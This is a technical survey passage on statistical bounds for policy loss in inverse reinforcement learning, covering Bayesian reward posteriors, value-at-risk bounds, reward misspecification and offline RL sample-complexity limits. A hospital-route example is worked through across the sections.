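| Zhao and colleagues | Log with the demonstrator's actions | Optimal demonstrator, log covers the evaluated policy | Error in that policy's value for each V and g, with no reward too high | H⁴S²C/ε² episodes |
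| Zhu and colleagues | Comparisons | Bradley–Terry raters, linear reward, comparisons cover the best policy | Policy loss | dΛ²/(κ²ε²) comparisons |
| Wu and colleagues | Comparisons | True preferences in the learner's class, data cover the best penalised policy | Loss in the penalised objective | 1/ε comparisons, for fixed η |

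## Bayesian bounds on policy loss

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns a probability to every reward, whereas a feasible reward set does not distinguish likely rewards from unlikely ones. An analyst can use these probabilities to bound the policy loss from the available demonstrations, even if there is only one. This is a credible bound, so it is conditional on a prior and a behaviour model.

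### A posterior over rewards

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced the method in 2007. It applies Bayes' rule to the reward R and the demonstrations D:

P(R | D) is proportional to P(D | R) × P(R).

The prior is P(R), and the behaviour model supplies the likelihood P(D | R). Under Brown and Niekum's rule, known as softmax, the likelihood is the product, over all demonstrated states and actions, of

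exp(c·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(c·Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b available in s.

In the ward, route B beats route A by 3 − 8w_t, so a nurse takes B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−c(3 − 8w_t))). Suppose the prior on w_t is uniform, c is 1, and the robot copies the nurse after she takes B once. The robot has a policy loss only if w_t exceeds 3/8. The probability of this falls from 62.5% under the prior to 23% under the posterior, and the loss is at most 1.76 with 95% probability. After the nurse takes B ten times, the probability of any loss is 0.03% and the 95% limit is zero. Unlike an optimal nurse's repeated trips, hers are informative, because ten identical choices would be unlikely if she found the routes about equally good.

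Larger tasks have no such simple formula, so analysts sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the possible rewards. At each step the program proposes a small change to the weights. It accepts the change if the posterior probability rises, and otherwise with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. In the long run, the walk visits each region of rewards in proportion to its posterior probability. The method is slow because every proposal requires new Q-values, which means solving the whole decision problem again.

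### Choosing the 961st loss

Brown and Niekum turn these samples into a bound on the loss of any chosen policy π:

1. Sample N rewards from the posterior.
2. Compute the policy loss of π under each sampled reward.
3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Return the kth smallest, where k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

Here z is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ, or 1.645 for δ = 0.05.

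The target is the α-quantile of the posterior loss, known in finance as the value at risk. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, the sample quantile is the 950th smallest loss, which would fall below the true quantile about half the time. Each independent sample has a 95% chance of lying below the true quantile, so the number below it has a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of 6.9. The formula gives 950 + 11.3 − 0.5 = 960.8, so the algorithm returns the 961st smallest loss.

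The normal approximation makes this very slightly too low. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) gives the exact binomial probability. By its formula, the 961st loss reaches the quantile with 94.0% confidence and the 962nd with 95.7%. By the same formula, at least 59 independent samples are necessary, since the largest of N falls short of the quantile with probability 0.95ᴺ.

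A more serious difficulty is that successive MCMC samples aren't independent, because each differs from the last by only one small step. If 1,000 samples contain only as much information as 50 independent ones, we can be only about 92% confident that even the largest sampled loss reaches the quantile. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, acknowledge that the bound assumes independent samples. They discard the first 100 steps of each 10,000-step run and keep only every 20th sample after that, which leaves 495. Thinning reduces the correlation, but it can't help if the walk never reached some region of plausible rewards.

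### What α and δ leave out

More sampling reduces the Monte Carlo error, which δ accounts for. With a million samples, the algorithm returns the 950,358th smallest loss, so the margin above the quantile shrinks from 1.1% of the samples to 0.04%. However many samples are drawn, rewards with a total posterior probability of 5% may still give a loss above the quantile.

The prior, likelihood and features define the posterior, which the algorithm takes as given, so neither α nor δ accounts for a wrong prior, a wrong likelihood or a missing feature. More samples make the quantile estimate more precise, but they don't correct a wrong posterior.

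Credible bounds have a limited frequency interpretation. If true rewards come from the prior and demonstrators follow the likelihood, the exact 95% quantile covers the true loss in at least 95% of cases, averaged over rewards. For a particular reward, it may fail every time. Suppose nurses act optimally and their weights on time, w_t, are uniform between 0 and 1. If a nurse takes route B and the robot takes route A, the 95% bound on the robot's loss is 2.85. For a nurse who cares only about patients, the loss is 3. She always takes B, so repeating the experiment with her always gives a bound that is too low. An analyst whose prior favors valuing time, with density 2w_t, would report a bound of 2.33, which is too low for more nurses.

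### Grids and traffic

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9-by-9 grids. Each cell had one of eight terrain types, whose rewards the learner didn't know. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise, and γ was 0.9. The simulated demonstrator was optimal, each demonstration lasted 100 steps, and c was 100. Brown and Niekum evaluated a policy from Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm so that they could compare their bound with Syed and Schapire's.

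| Bound on policy loss | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, α = 0.95 | 0.9372 | 0.2532 | 0.1328 | 98% |
| Bayesian, α = 0.99 | 1.1428 | 0.2937 | 0.1535 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

Accuracy here is the share of grids where the bound was at least as large as the true loss. Syed and Schapire's bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to bound the loss at 0.9372. With fewer than about 200 demonstrations, it is uninformative because it exceeds 10, and no policy on these grids can lose more than that.

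The comparison is a little unfair, because the older bound holds for every reward in its class and needs no prior or softmax rule. The experiment drew the true weights uniformly, as the Bayesian prior assumed, and the demonstrator was as reliable as c = 100 implies. A correct sampler should cover the true value about 95% of the time under these conditions, so the observed 98% is evidence that the computation works, but not that the bound would hold for human demonstrators.

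A second test had no true reward and checked only whether the bound ranked three driving policies sensibly. The single demonstration was 100 steps of driving on a three-lane highway, with random lane changes and no collisions. The baseline was a worst-case bound, equal to the largest difference between the demonstration and the policy in the expected total of any one feature.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Bayesian bound, α = 0.95 |
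|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, pays no attention to cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last because that driver spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. The bound assumes a reward that makes lane choice all-important, although the demonstrator changed lanes at random and so clearly didn't care about it. Similarly, in the ward, when the nurse takes B and the robot takes A, the worst-case bound is 5, the difference in minutes, which would be the loss if she enjoyed long trips. The Bayesian bound uses her actions to give less weight to such rewards.

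### How much to trust the demonstrator

Brown and Niekum then made the grid demonstrator unreliable, so that in each state it took an optimal action with probability 80% and a random one with probability 20%. For c above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound. At c = 50, they often understated the true loss. Earlier studies had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations, so 50 was not unusual.

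The softmax rule explains the failure. If a random action lowers the return by 0.5, the rule makes it exp(−0.5c) times as likely as the best action, which is 8% for c = 5 and about one in 70 billion for c = 50. At c = 50, one such action nearly rules out the true reward, and the posterior shifts to rewards under which that action was good. Losses under those rewards may be largely unrelated to the loss under the true one. No value of c describes this demonstrator exactly, because softmax mistakes become rarer the more they lower the return, but random ones don't. The results at moderate c therefore also show that the method tolerates some error in the likelihood.

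Consider a nurse in the ward with w_t = 1/2, for whom route A is better by 1. If her true c is 1, she takes route B on 27% of trips. Suppose the robot sees only one trip, on which she takes route B, and copies her. An analyst who assumes c = 1 reports a 95% bound of 1.76, which is above the true loss of 1. An analyst who assumes c = 5 gives only 4.6% probability to any loss, and so reports a 95% bound of zero, which is below the true loss.

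A higher c therefore makes the bound both tighter and less safe. Because c multiplies Q, the right value also depends on the scale of the reward, and c is meaningless unless the analyst has fixed that scale. Brown and Niekum left tuning c to future work.

Their implementation also removes duplicate state-action pairs, because the likelihood is sensitive to pairs that appear very often. This discards the frequencies that could show which choices were mistakes. A nurse who took B on 99 trips and A on one would look the same as a nurse who took each route 50 times. With a uniform prior, the most probable weight for both nurses would be 3/8, at which the two routes are equally good.

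*Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* reports a subtler bias, in which the softmax likelihood tends to favour shaped rewards, such as one given for progress towards a goal, over a sparse reward given only on arrival. If the true reward is sparse, the sampler may seldom visit similar rewards.

### Ranked demonstrations and video games

Solving a decision problem for every proposed reward is feasible on a small grid but not in a video game played from screen images. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid this step by using ranked demonstrations. Their method, Bayesian reward extrapolation, uses the Bradley–Terry model as the likelihood. The probability that trajectory j ranks above trajectory i depends only on their predicted returns, so the sampler needs no Q-values.

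A neural network learns 64 features of the game screen and is then frozen. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so the program can add up the features of each demonstration once and reuse the totals for every proposed reward. With 12 demonstrations, and hence 66 ranked pairs, the program drew 100,000 rewards in about five minutes on a laptop. The ordinary method would have taken more than ten hours of training for a single reward.

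Bounding a policy's return instead of its loss avoids having to find the best policy for every sampled reward. The lower bound is the 5% quantile of the policy's return under the posterior over rewards.

| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 5% bound | Actual game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, weakest trained policy | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 |
| Beam Rider, strongest trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
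| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, weakest trained policy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, strongest trained policy | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, optimises the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing keeps the game running until the emulator stops it, so a learned reward that adds a little for every moment of play makes this policy look excellent on average. The 5% bound shows that this average is misleading. In Breakout, however, the bound ranks doing nothing above the weakest trained policy and ranks the best policy last. That policy scores 401, but the best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings contained no evidence about play at that level. Adding one game by the best policy, ranked above the rest, and one by the idle policy, ranked below them, changed the two policies'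 bounds to 289.1 and −13.5, respectively.

These results show that the bounds can often rank policies correctly. They don't show whether the bounds hold at the stated rate, because predicted returns aren't in game points. The posterior also omits uncertainty about the 64 frozen features.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends a similar shortcut for language models. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model gives each response a single score without an estimate of its uncertainty. To estimate it, developers can train several models and measure their disagreement, or put a posterior on the last layer alone. With either method, caution based on the variance helps only if the variance tracks the model's actual epistemic uncertainty.

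### Policies that hedge

A robot could also use the posterior to choose its policy. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) point out that optimising value at risk is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is efficient on every problem, and that value at risk doesn't reflect how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are. They instead use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst cases. For the ward robot that copied one trip under c = 5, the 95% value at risk is zero, but the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 0.22.

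Their algorithm maximises

λ × (mean performance) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of performance),

where λ runs from 0 for a fully cautious robot to 1 for one that cares only about the average. For finite problems with known dynamics, this is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous tasks with unknown dynamics.

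Suppose the posterior gives 80% probability to w_t = 1/4 and 20% to w_t = 1/2. Route B has an expected loss of 0.2 and route A of 0.8, so a robot with λ = 1 takes B. If performance is the negative of the policy loss and the CVaR covers the worst 10% of cases, a robot with λ = 0 chooses between the routes by tossing a fair coin, which limits its expected loss to 0.5 under either weight. The robot switches from the coin to B at λ = 0.625. If performance means return instead, the robot with λ = 0 always takes A, because the worst cases all have w_t = 1/2, where A costs 3.5 and B costs 4.5. A hospital that wants a cautious robot therefore also has to decide whether the robot should guard against high costs or avoidable ones.

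### When to stop asking

The bound tends to tighten as demonstrations arrive, so a robot can use it to decide when it has enough demonstrations. In Brown and Niekum's first version, the robot recomputes the bound after each demonstration and stops when the bound falls below a tolerance. On one small grid, the bounds fell below 0.0074 after two demonstrations, correctly indicating that a third would add nothing.

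A tolerance in units of reward is hard to choose, so Trinh and colleagues divide the policy loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random. A value of 0.3 then means 30% of the random policy's loss. However, the normalised loss does not show how much a mistake matters. In the ward, a random robot takes the wrong route half the time, so always taking the wrong route gives a normalised loss of 2, whether the nurse would hardly notice the difference or mind it very much.

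The experiments covered two discrete and two continuous simulated tasks, with α = 0.95 and optimal demonstrations. In the discrete tasks, the test's decisions to stop were almost always right, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a rule that checks the robot against held-out demonstrations. With added noise, false declarations of sufficiency stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

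The test was also run with 11 people, who demonstrated a grid task and a driving task for reward functions they had received or designed. About 14% of their grid actions and 8% of their driving actions were suboptimal. The robot stopped after seeing 22% of the states in the grid task and 25% in the driving task, compared with 45% to 69% for the two alternative rules. Participants rated the resulting policies 4.31 and 4.15 out of 5, the highest averages, but the differences in ratings weren't statistically significant. These results are encouraging for a first test with people, but 11 participants are too few to measure how often a 95% bound fails.

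If the prior and likelihood are right, the robot can check after every demonstration and stop at any point without changing what α means, because the posterior already takes all the data into account. But Monte Carlo error accumulates, so over 20 checks the chance of at least one bad order statistic can be far above 5%. Drawing more samples and using a smaller δ fixes this with little extra computation.

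The robot can also use the value-at-risk bound to choose what to ask, as in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). When Trinh and colleagues had the robot request a demonstration in the state with the highest bound, it needed about 13% fewer states. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) object in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a high loss from some starting state may come from a later choice. In their example, the robot makes two choices in sequence, the first worth plus or minus 2 and the second plus or minus 10. If later rewards are barely discounted, the rule asks about the first choice, because the loss from there includes both possible mistakes, although an answer about the second would reduce the expected loss more.

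Their alternative is to request the demonstration expected to reveal most about whether the robot's action in each state is nearly optimal. They prove an upper bound on the expected number of queries needed before some policy has a loss below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the first such result for active learning from noisy demonstrators. However, the probability is over the reward posterior, with c known, whereas the PAC guarantees in the previous section are over repeated data sets. The bound is very loose. For ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, c = 2, a tolerance of 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 2.1 million queries of one action each. On random grids of 100 cells with two starting states, a variant of the method met the criterion with ε = δ = 0.1 after 50 queries. The value-at-risk rule did worse there, but roughly matched the new methods on smaller grids where the robot could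 start anywhere.

### Checking calibration

Faster methods approximate the posterior, and the approximation can be badly overconfident. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) measured how often each method's 90% credible interval for a cell's reward contained the true reward. They used 100 random grids of 8 by 8 cells with known rewards. The learner saw five demonstrations of five steps each, which covered at most 25 of the 64 cells.

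| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| ValueWalk (MCMC sampling) | 88.8% |
| QVIRL (the new method) | 90.1% |
| AVRIL (an earlier fast approximation) | 52.1% |

QVIRL fits a joint normal distribution to the optimal Q-values and derives the rewards from it in one step. Deriving Q-values from rewards would require solving the decision problem. AVRIL keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values and so loses much of the uncertainty. An analyst who put AVRIL's samples into the sorting algorithm would get a bound with the same α and δ as before, and the output would not show that this uncertainty was missing.

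Good coverage for individual rewards doesn't ensure a good bound on policy loss, because the bound depends on the tail of the posterior and on how errors in different states combine. There is some sign that QVIRL's posterior is weaker in the tail. When policies were optimised for the worst 10% of rewards, ValueWalk's policy averaged 62.1 in those cases and QVIRL's 49.7, on a scale where a random policy's true return is 0 and the best policy's is 100. QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels about as well as a leading non-Bayesian method, but the paper reports no coverage for those games. On the grids, the simulated expert chose its actions by the softmax rule with c = 2, so good coverage has been shown only for a demonstrator who errs as the likelihood assumes.

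## When the true reward is outside the model

Most of the bounds on policy loss so far assume realizability, meaning that the true reward lies in the class the learner searches. If a nurse cares about something besides minutes and disturbed patients, every reward in the class is wrong, and more data only helps the learner choose among them.

### Reward, value function and policy

Realizability can refer to three different functions, and a guarantee may need one without needing the others.

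*Reward realizability* means that the true reward is in the model class. Brown and Niekum's bound, feature matching, and Zhu and colleagues' bound for comparisons all require it, and all three model the reward as a weighted sum of known features.

*Value-function realizability* means that the class contains the action values Q(s, a) of a given policy or the best one. Methods that fit a value function to old data need it, but reward realizability doesn't imply it. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, Q is the same weighted sum of the features' expected future totals, which can depend on the state in complicated ways. Abbeel and Ng avoid this problem by assuming known dynamics.

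*Expert realizability* means that the demonstrator's policy is in the learner's class of policies. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions without learning a reward, usually assumes this. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, doubt that it holds for people, whose behaviour can change over time or depend on things nobody recorded. They assume instead that every policy's Q-function is linear in d known features. Their algorithm, SPOIL, comes within ε of any expert's return after about d/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) trajectories. With γ = 0.9 this is 100 times as many as feature matching needs, but SPOIL doesn't require known dynamics.

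| Guarantee | Reward in the class | Value function in the class | Expert's policy in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling with recorded rewards | No | No | No |
| Brown and Niekum's Bayesian bound | Yes | No | No |
| Feature matching, known dynamics | Yes | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues' bound from comparisons | Yes | No | No |
| Behaviour cloning | No | No | Yes |
| SPOIL | Only through Q | Yes, for every policy | No |

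### An infection risk the model lacks

Suppose a nurse's weight on time, w_t, is 0.2, and route B passes infectious patients, which adds 2 to its cost. Route A costs her 3.2 and route B costs 1.8 + 2 = 3.8, so she takes A. The robot's model includes only minutes and disturbed patients. Under this model, an optimal nurse would take A only if w_t were at least 3/8, so the robot infers that her w_t is at least 3/8.

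The mistake does no harm in this ward because the robot also takes A. Then the hospital moves the robot to a ward with the same two routes but no infectious patients. Route B now costs 1.8, but the robot still takes A and loses 1.4. A thousand more demonstrations in the first ward would not help, because the nurse would take A every time.

A missing feature can also make feature matching fail when the ward stays the same. Suppose a back staircase takes 4 minutes and disturbs 3 patients, like route A, but passes the infectious patients. Its totals match the nurse's, so Abbeel and Ng's algorithm may choose it, with a policy loss of 2. Behaviour cloning would choose A, because it copies her actions instead of their measured consequences.

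### Where a misspecified posterior goes

A Bayesian learner usually becomes certain even when no reward in its class is right. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that the posterior concentrates near the members of the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each member, this divergence is the average, over data from the true process, of the logarithm of the ratio of the data's true probability to the probability that member gives them.

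With n independent observations, the log odds between two weights grow roughly as n times the difference in their divergences, so any weight with a larger divergence than the best one loses probability exponentially fast. This result needs further conditions. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples where the standard assumption, that the prior puts some probability near the closest member, is not enough.

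Suppose the nurse follows the softmax rule with c = 1 under her true costs. Route A is better by 0.6, so she takes it on 65% of trips. In the robot's model, A is better by 8w_t − 3, which equals 0.6 when w_t is 0.45. At that weight, the model matches her choice probabilities exactly, so the divergence is zero. At the true weight of 0.2, the model predicts that she takes A on 20% of trips, and the divergence is 0.47. After 100 trips, the posterior density at 0.2 is typically about 10²⁰ times lower than at 0.45.

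The credible bound gets worse as data accumulate. Suppose the prior is uniform and the hospital wants to bound the loss from taking A in the ward without infectious patients, where the true loss is 1.4. If the nurse takes A on 6 of her first 10 trips, the 95% limit is 0.64. If she takes A on 65 of her first 100, the limit is zero, and the posterior gives only about 0.1% probability to any loss. Both limits are below the true loss, but the first still allows for some loss.

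The posterior's width can be wrong as well as its centre. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) describes a 2012 theorem by Kleijn and van der Vaart. Under regularity conditions, a misspecified posterior is approximately normal around the maximum-likelihood estimate, but its covariance generally doesn't match the estimate's actual sampling variability. The paper notes that credible sets can then have coverage arbitrarily far from the stated level, even when the model identifies the quantity of interest correctly.

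For example, the nurse might choose a route once a night and use it for all ten trips. A model that treats the trips as independent counts each decision ten times, which makes its intervals too narrow by a factor of √10. A nominal 95% interval would contain even the weight the posterior converges to, 0.45, in only about 46% of repetitions.

*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) extends the theory to well-specified and misspecified models with concave log-likelihoods and log-concave priors, without the usual smoothness conditions. The log-likelihood of the nurse's route choices is concave in w_t, and the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is concave in the weights of a linear reward. So even a simple, well-behaved model can give a narrow posterior around the wrong reward.

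### Guarantees with an approximation error

An agnostic guarantee doesn't assume that the model class contains the true reward. Its bound has two terms. The approximation error depends on how close the best reward in the class is to the true reward, and the estimation error shrinks with more data.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, prove such a bound for imitation when the learner cannot reproduce the expert's policy. Their algorithm assumes known dynamics and a finite policy class Π. With N expert samples and probability at least 1 − δ, its return falls short of the expert's by at most

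(3/(1 − γ)) × min ‖d^π − d^E‖₁ + (1/(1 − γ)) × √((ln|Π| + ln(1/δ))/N),

up to constants and logarithms in the second term. Here d^π and d^E are the distributions of states and actions that policy π and the expert produce, and the minimum is over the policies in Π.

Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the closest policy in the class differs from the expert in 5% of its experience. The distance is then 0.1, and the first term is 3, where returns can reach 10. The guarantee is loose, because that policy falls short of the expert by at most 0.5. No number of demonstrations removes the term, because demonstrations don't add policies to the class.

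Such limits are common in robotics. A self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to, and a robot arm without a sense of touch may bring a peg to a hole but be unable to insert it. Since the learner must make some mistakes, it has to find out which ones are serious, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that this requires interaction with the environment. Some efficient methods let the learner practise from states in the expert's demonstrations, so a humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from a halfway point that it can never reach by itself. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it helps to add starting states that good policies within the learner's abilities would reach.

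Algorithms that discard every policy inconsistent with the data need a different fix. If the expert's policy is outside the class, they may discard every policy or keep only ones that differ from the expert's. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) penalizes disagreement with the data instead of requiring exact agreement, and measures misspecification by the best policy in the class.

The approximation error of a learned reward has to cover the situations in which the robot will work. Across both wards, the closest reward in the robot's class has w_t of about 0.31. It gives route B a cost of 2.8, which is 1 too low in the first ward and 1 too high in the second. A reward that is wrong by up to 1 on each route can cause a policy loss of up to 2, so a guarantee based on reward error would allow a loss of up to 2. Nobody could calculate the approximation error from demonstrations in the first ward alone,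 because a weight of 0.45 fits the nurse's choices there perfectly.

### Value functions and old data

The exact importance-sampling bound requires no assumption about the value function, but the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A correct class of value functions may not prevent this exponential growth. In ordinary regression, by contrast, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with d if the outcome is linear in d features and the data cover every direction.

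Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that estimating a policy's return from offline data can require a number of samples exponential in the number of steps. They assume that Q is linear in d known features for every policy, and that the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. Even then, for any algorithm, there is an H-step problem where it needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples to estimate a policy's return to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

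With d = 20 and H = 10, each step has ten ordinary states and one special state, and the data contain only the ordinary ones. The special state's features are the sum of ten ordinary feature vectors, divided by √10. Because Q is linear, the special state's value is √10 times the value of taking the first of two actions in an ordinary state. That action leads to the next step's special state, so the value is multiplied by √10 at each step back from the end, or by 100,000 over all ten steps.

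All the rewards in the data are zero until the last step, when each ordinary state gives a reward of +1 or −1. If the two are equally likely, a policy that starts in the special state has a return of zero. If the average reward is 0.00001, the policy's return is 1. The learner needs around 10¹⁰ samples to distinguish these cases. Although the features are correct and the estimate is unbiased, a small error at the last step becomes a huge one at the first.

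*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) addresses the objection that the data never contain the special states by using a stronger notion of coverage, called concentrability. In its theorem, no policy reaches any state and action more than 16 times as often as the pair appears in the data. There are two actions, and the class consists of two functions, one of which is the Q-function of every policy. Even so, any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, has a policy loss of at least a constant times 1/(1 − γ) in some problem of this kind. Since S can be arbitrarily large, no sample size is enough for all such problems.

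Their construction hides the answer among states that no policy can reach. At the start, one action earns about 3/8 per step from then on. The other leads to a random member of a hidden subset of intermediate states. From there, the agent moves either to a state that pays 1 per step or to one that pays nothing. The data mix the hidden subset with unreachable intermediate states, which never lead to the paying state. There are two possibilities:

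- The subset contains half of the intermediate states, and each leads to the paying state a quarter of the time. The second action is then worth about 1/4 per step, and the first action is better.
- The subset contains a quarter of them, and each leads there half the time. The second action is then worth about 1/2, and it is the better one.

In both cases, one-eighth of the recorded moves from intermediate states end in the rewarded state, so the overall frequencies are the same. Only repeated visits to the same intermediate states can distinguish the cases, and these are rare when there are many states. A second theorem gives a similar result for data that real policies collected, but the required sample size is then the smallest of a quantity polynomial in S, one exponential in the coverage coefficient and one exponential in the effective horizon.

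Several stronger conditions make learning possible with a polynomial amount of data.

| What the class must contain | What the data must cover |
|---|---|
| Q for the evaluated policy | Next steps under that policy, with little accumulated shift |
| Q, plus the one-step look-ahead from every member | Every policy, or all feature directions in the linear case |
| Q for the best policy | Every possible next state, in proportion to its probability from any state and action |
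| A penalised value function and a density ratio | One good policy |

The first condition is demanding. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the error bound contains the product of the shifts at each step, so a factor of 2 per step becomes 1,024 over ten steps and multiplies the number of samples needed by about a million.

The second condition, Bellman completeness, requires that for every function in the class, the class also contains its one-step look-ahead, which is the immediate reward plus the function's expected value at the next step. Adding a feature to a reward model preserves realizability, but adding a function to a complete class can break completeness, because the class must then also contain the new function's look-ahead. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Zanette, 2023) shows that when evaluating a policy whose Q is in the class, incompleteness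 increases the amount of data needed but doesn't leave an error that more data can't remove.

In the last row, the density ratio is how often a policy reaches a state and action, divided by how often that pair appears in the data. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, assume that the learner's function classes contain the density ratio and value function of the policy that is best under a penalty for departing from the data. The data then need to cover only that policy.

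Completeness doesn't have the same effect with such limited coverage. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, construct problems in which the class contains four functions, completeness holds, and the data cover the best policy well. The number of samples needed still grows with the number of states or with 1/Δ², whichever is smaller, where Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and any other. The learner can narrow down the value function considerably without knowing which policy is safe to use. Remedies include a large gap in value between actions and a penalty for departing from a reference policy, each combined with a condition that makes the value function easy to estimate.

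All these theorems concern data with recorded rewards, so the errors of a learned reward would be an additional problem.

### Looking for missing features

A robot can test whether any reward in its class explains what people do. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, infer the softmax parameter c together with the reward instead of fixing it in advance. If the person's behaviour looks nearly random under every reward in the class, the inferred c is low, and the robot treats this as a warning. In one example, a person pushes a robot arm closer to a table, but distance from the table isn't among the robot's features. They applied the method to demonstrations and to physical corrections of a seven-jointed arm.

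In the ward example, the method works only if the demonstrations come from both wards. Suppose the nurse always takes the better route, and the robot watches ten trips in each ward. The routes look the same to the robot in both wards, so it sees her take A ten times and B ten times in what appears to be the same situation. Averaged over a uniform prior on w_t, these choices are about 35 times as probable with c = 0 as with c = 5, so the robot has good reason to distrust its model. But if all 20 trips are in the first ward, she takes A every time. Those choices are about 560,000 times as probable with c = 5 as with c = 0, so the robot is confident in a reward that will fail in the second ward.

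A low c also doesn't show what is wrong, since a careless demonstrator could produce one too. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may mistake misspecification for slight noise, especially when its reward class is flexible enough to explain each human input in some way. They expect that resolving this would take much more input, enough that no single reward in that class could explain all of it.

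A related problem arises when the robot knows about a feature but the demonstrations barely address it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own consistency parameter βᵢ. Only the product of βᵢ and the feature's weight affects the likelihood, so more demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish a person who doesn't care about a feature from one who didn't attend to it.

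Their method looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, using simulations in which a policy does or doesn't optimise each feature as the comparison. The robot then names the doubtful feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. In simulated tests, a robot arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. After ten initial demonstrations, adding up to five that targeted doubtful features generally recovered the reward better than adding demonstrations that targeted random features.

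A study with 12 people tested the requests on a real robot arm. On a scale normalised by the range of true rewards, performance rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot just asked for more demonstrations and by 0.016 when it showed what it had learned before asking. These changes are small. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the explanations but not its ability to detect that feature.

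In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about doubtful ones, and chooses questions that reduce the remaining uncertainty. In simulation, this improved the normalised reward after five questions by an average of 13% over standard active learning, and by 30.8% in the best case. Another study with 12 people found that both the revised prior and the explanations helped, but again the researchers supplied the correct list of doubtful features. In simulation, wrongly doubting a well-demonstrated feature made the robot perform worse until it had asked enough questions to relearn the weight.

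Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so they could not discover the infection risk unless someone had already listed it. Even then they could miss it, because a language model classifies the features as relevant or irrelevant. The first method drops those classified as irrelevant, and the second starts their weights near zero.

If some reward in the class predicts the same behaviour as the true reward in every recorded situation, no test on the demonstrations alone can detect a missing feature. The wrong reward fits held-out demonstrations as well as the true one would, and collecting more demonstrations only makes the estimate more precise. To detect the missing feature, the hospital would have to watch the nurse in situations where infection risk varies separately from minutes and disturbances, or ask her why she avoids route B.

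## When the demonstrator errs

Even if the robot's model includes everything the nurse cares about, her mistakes can cause the robot to learn the wrong weights. How much these mistakes weaken a bound depends on their pattern.

*Random slips* have nothing to do with the reward. If a nurse turns the wrong way on 10% of trips, independently each time, the chance that she does so on half or more of 20 trips is at most 0.2%, by Hoeffding's inequality. The route she takes most often is almost certainly the one she prefers. The learner still has to allow for slips, since Brown and Niekum's bound often failed when it was computed on the assumption that a demonstrator with 20% random actions was nearly perfect.

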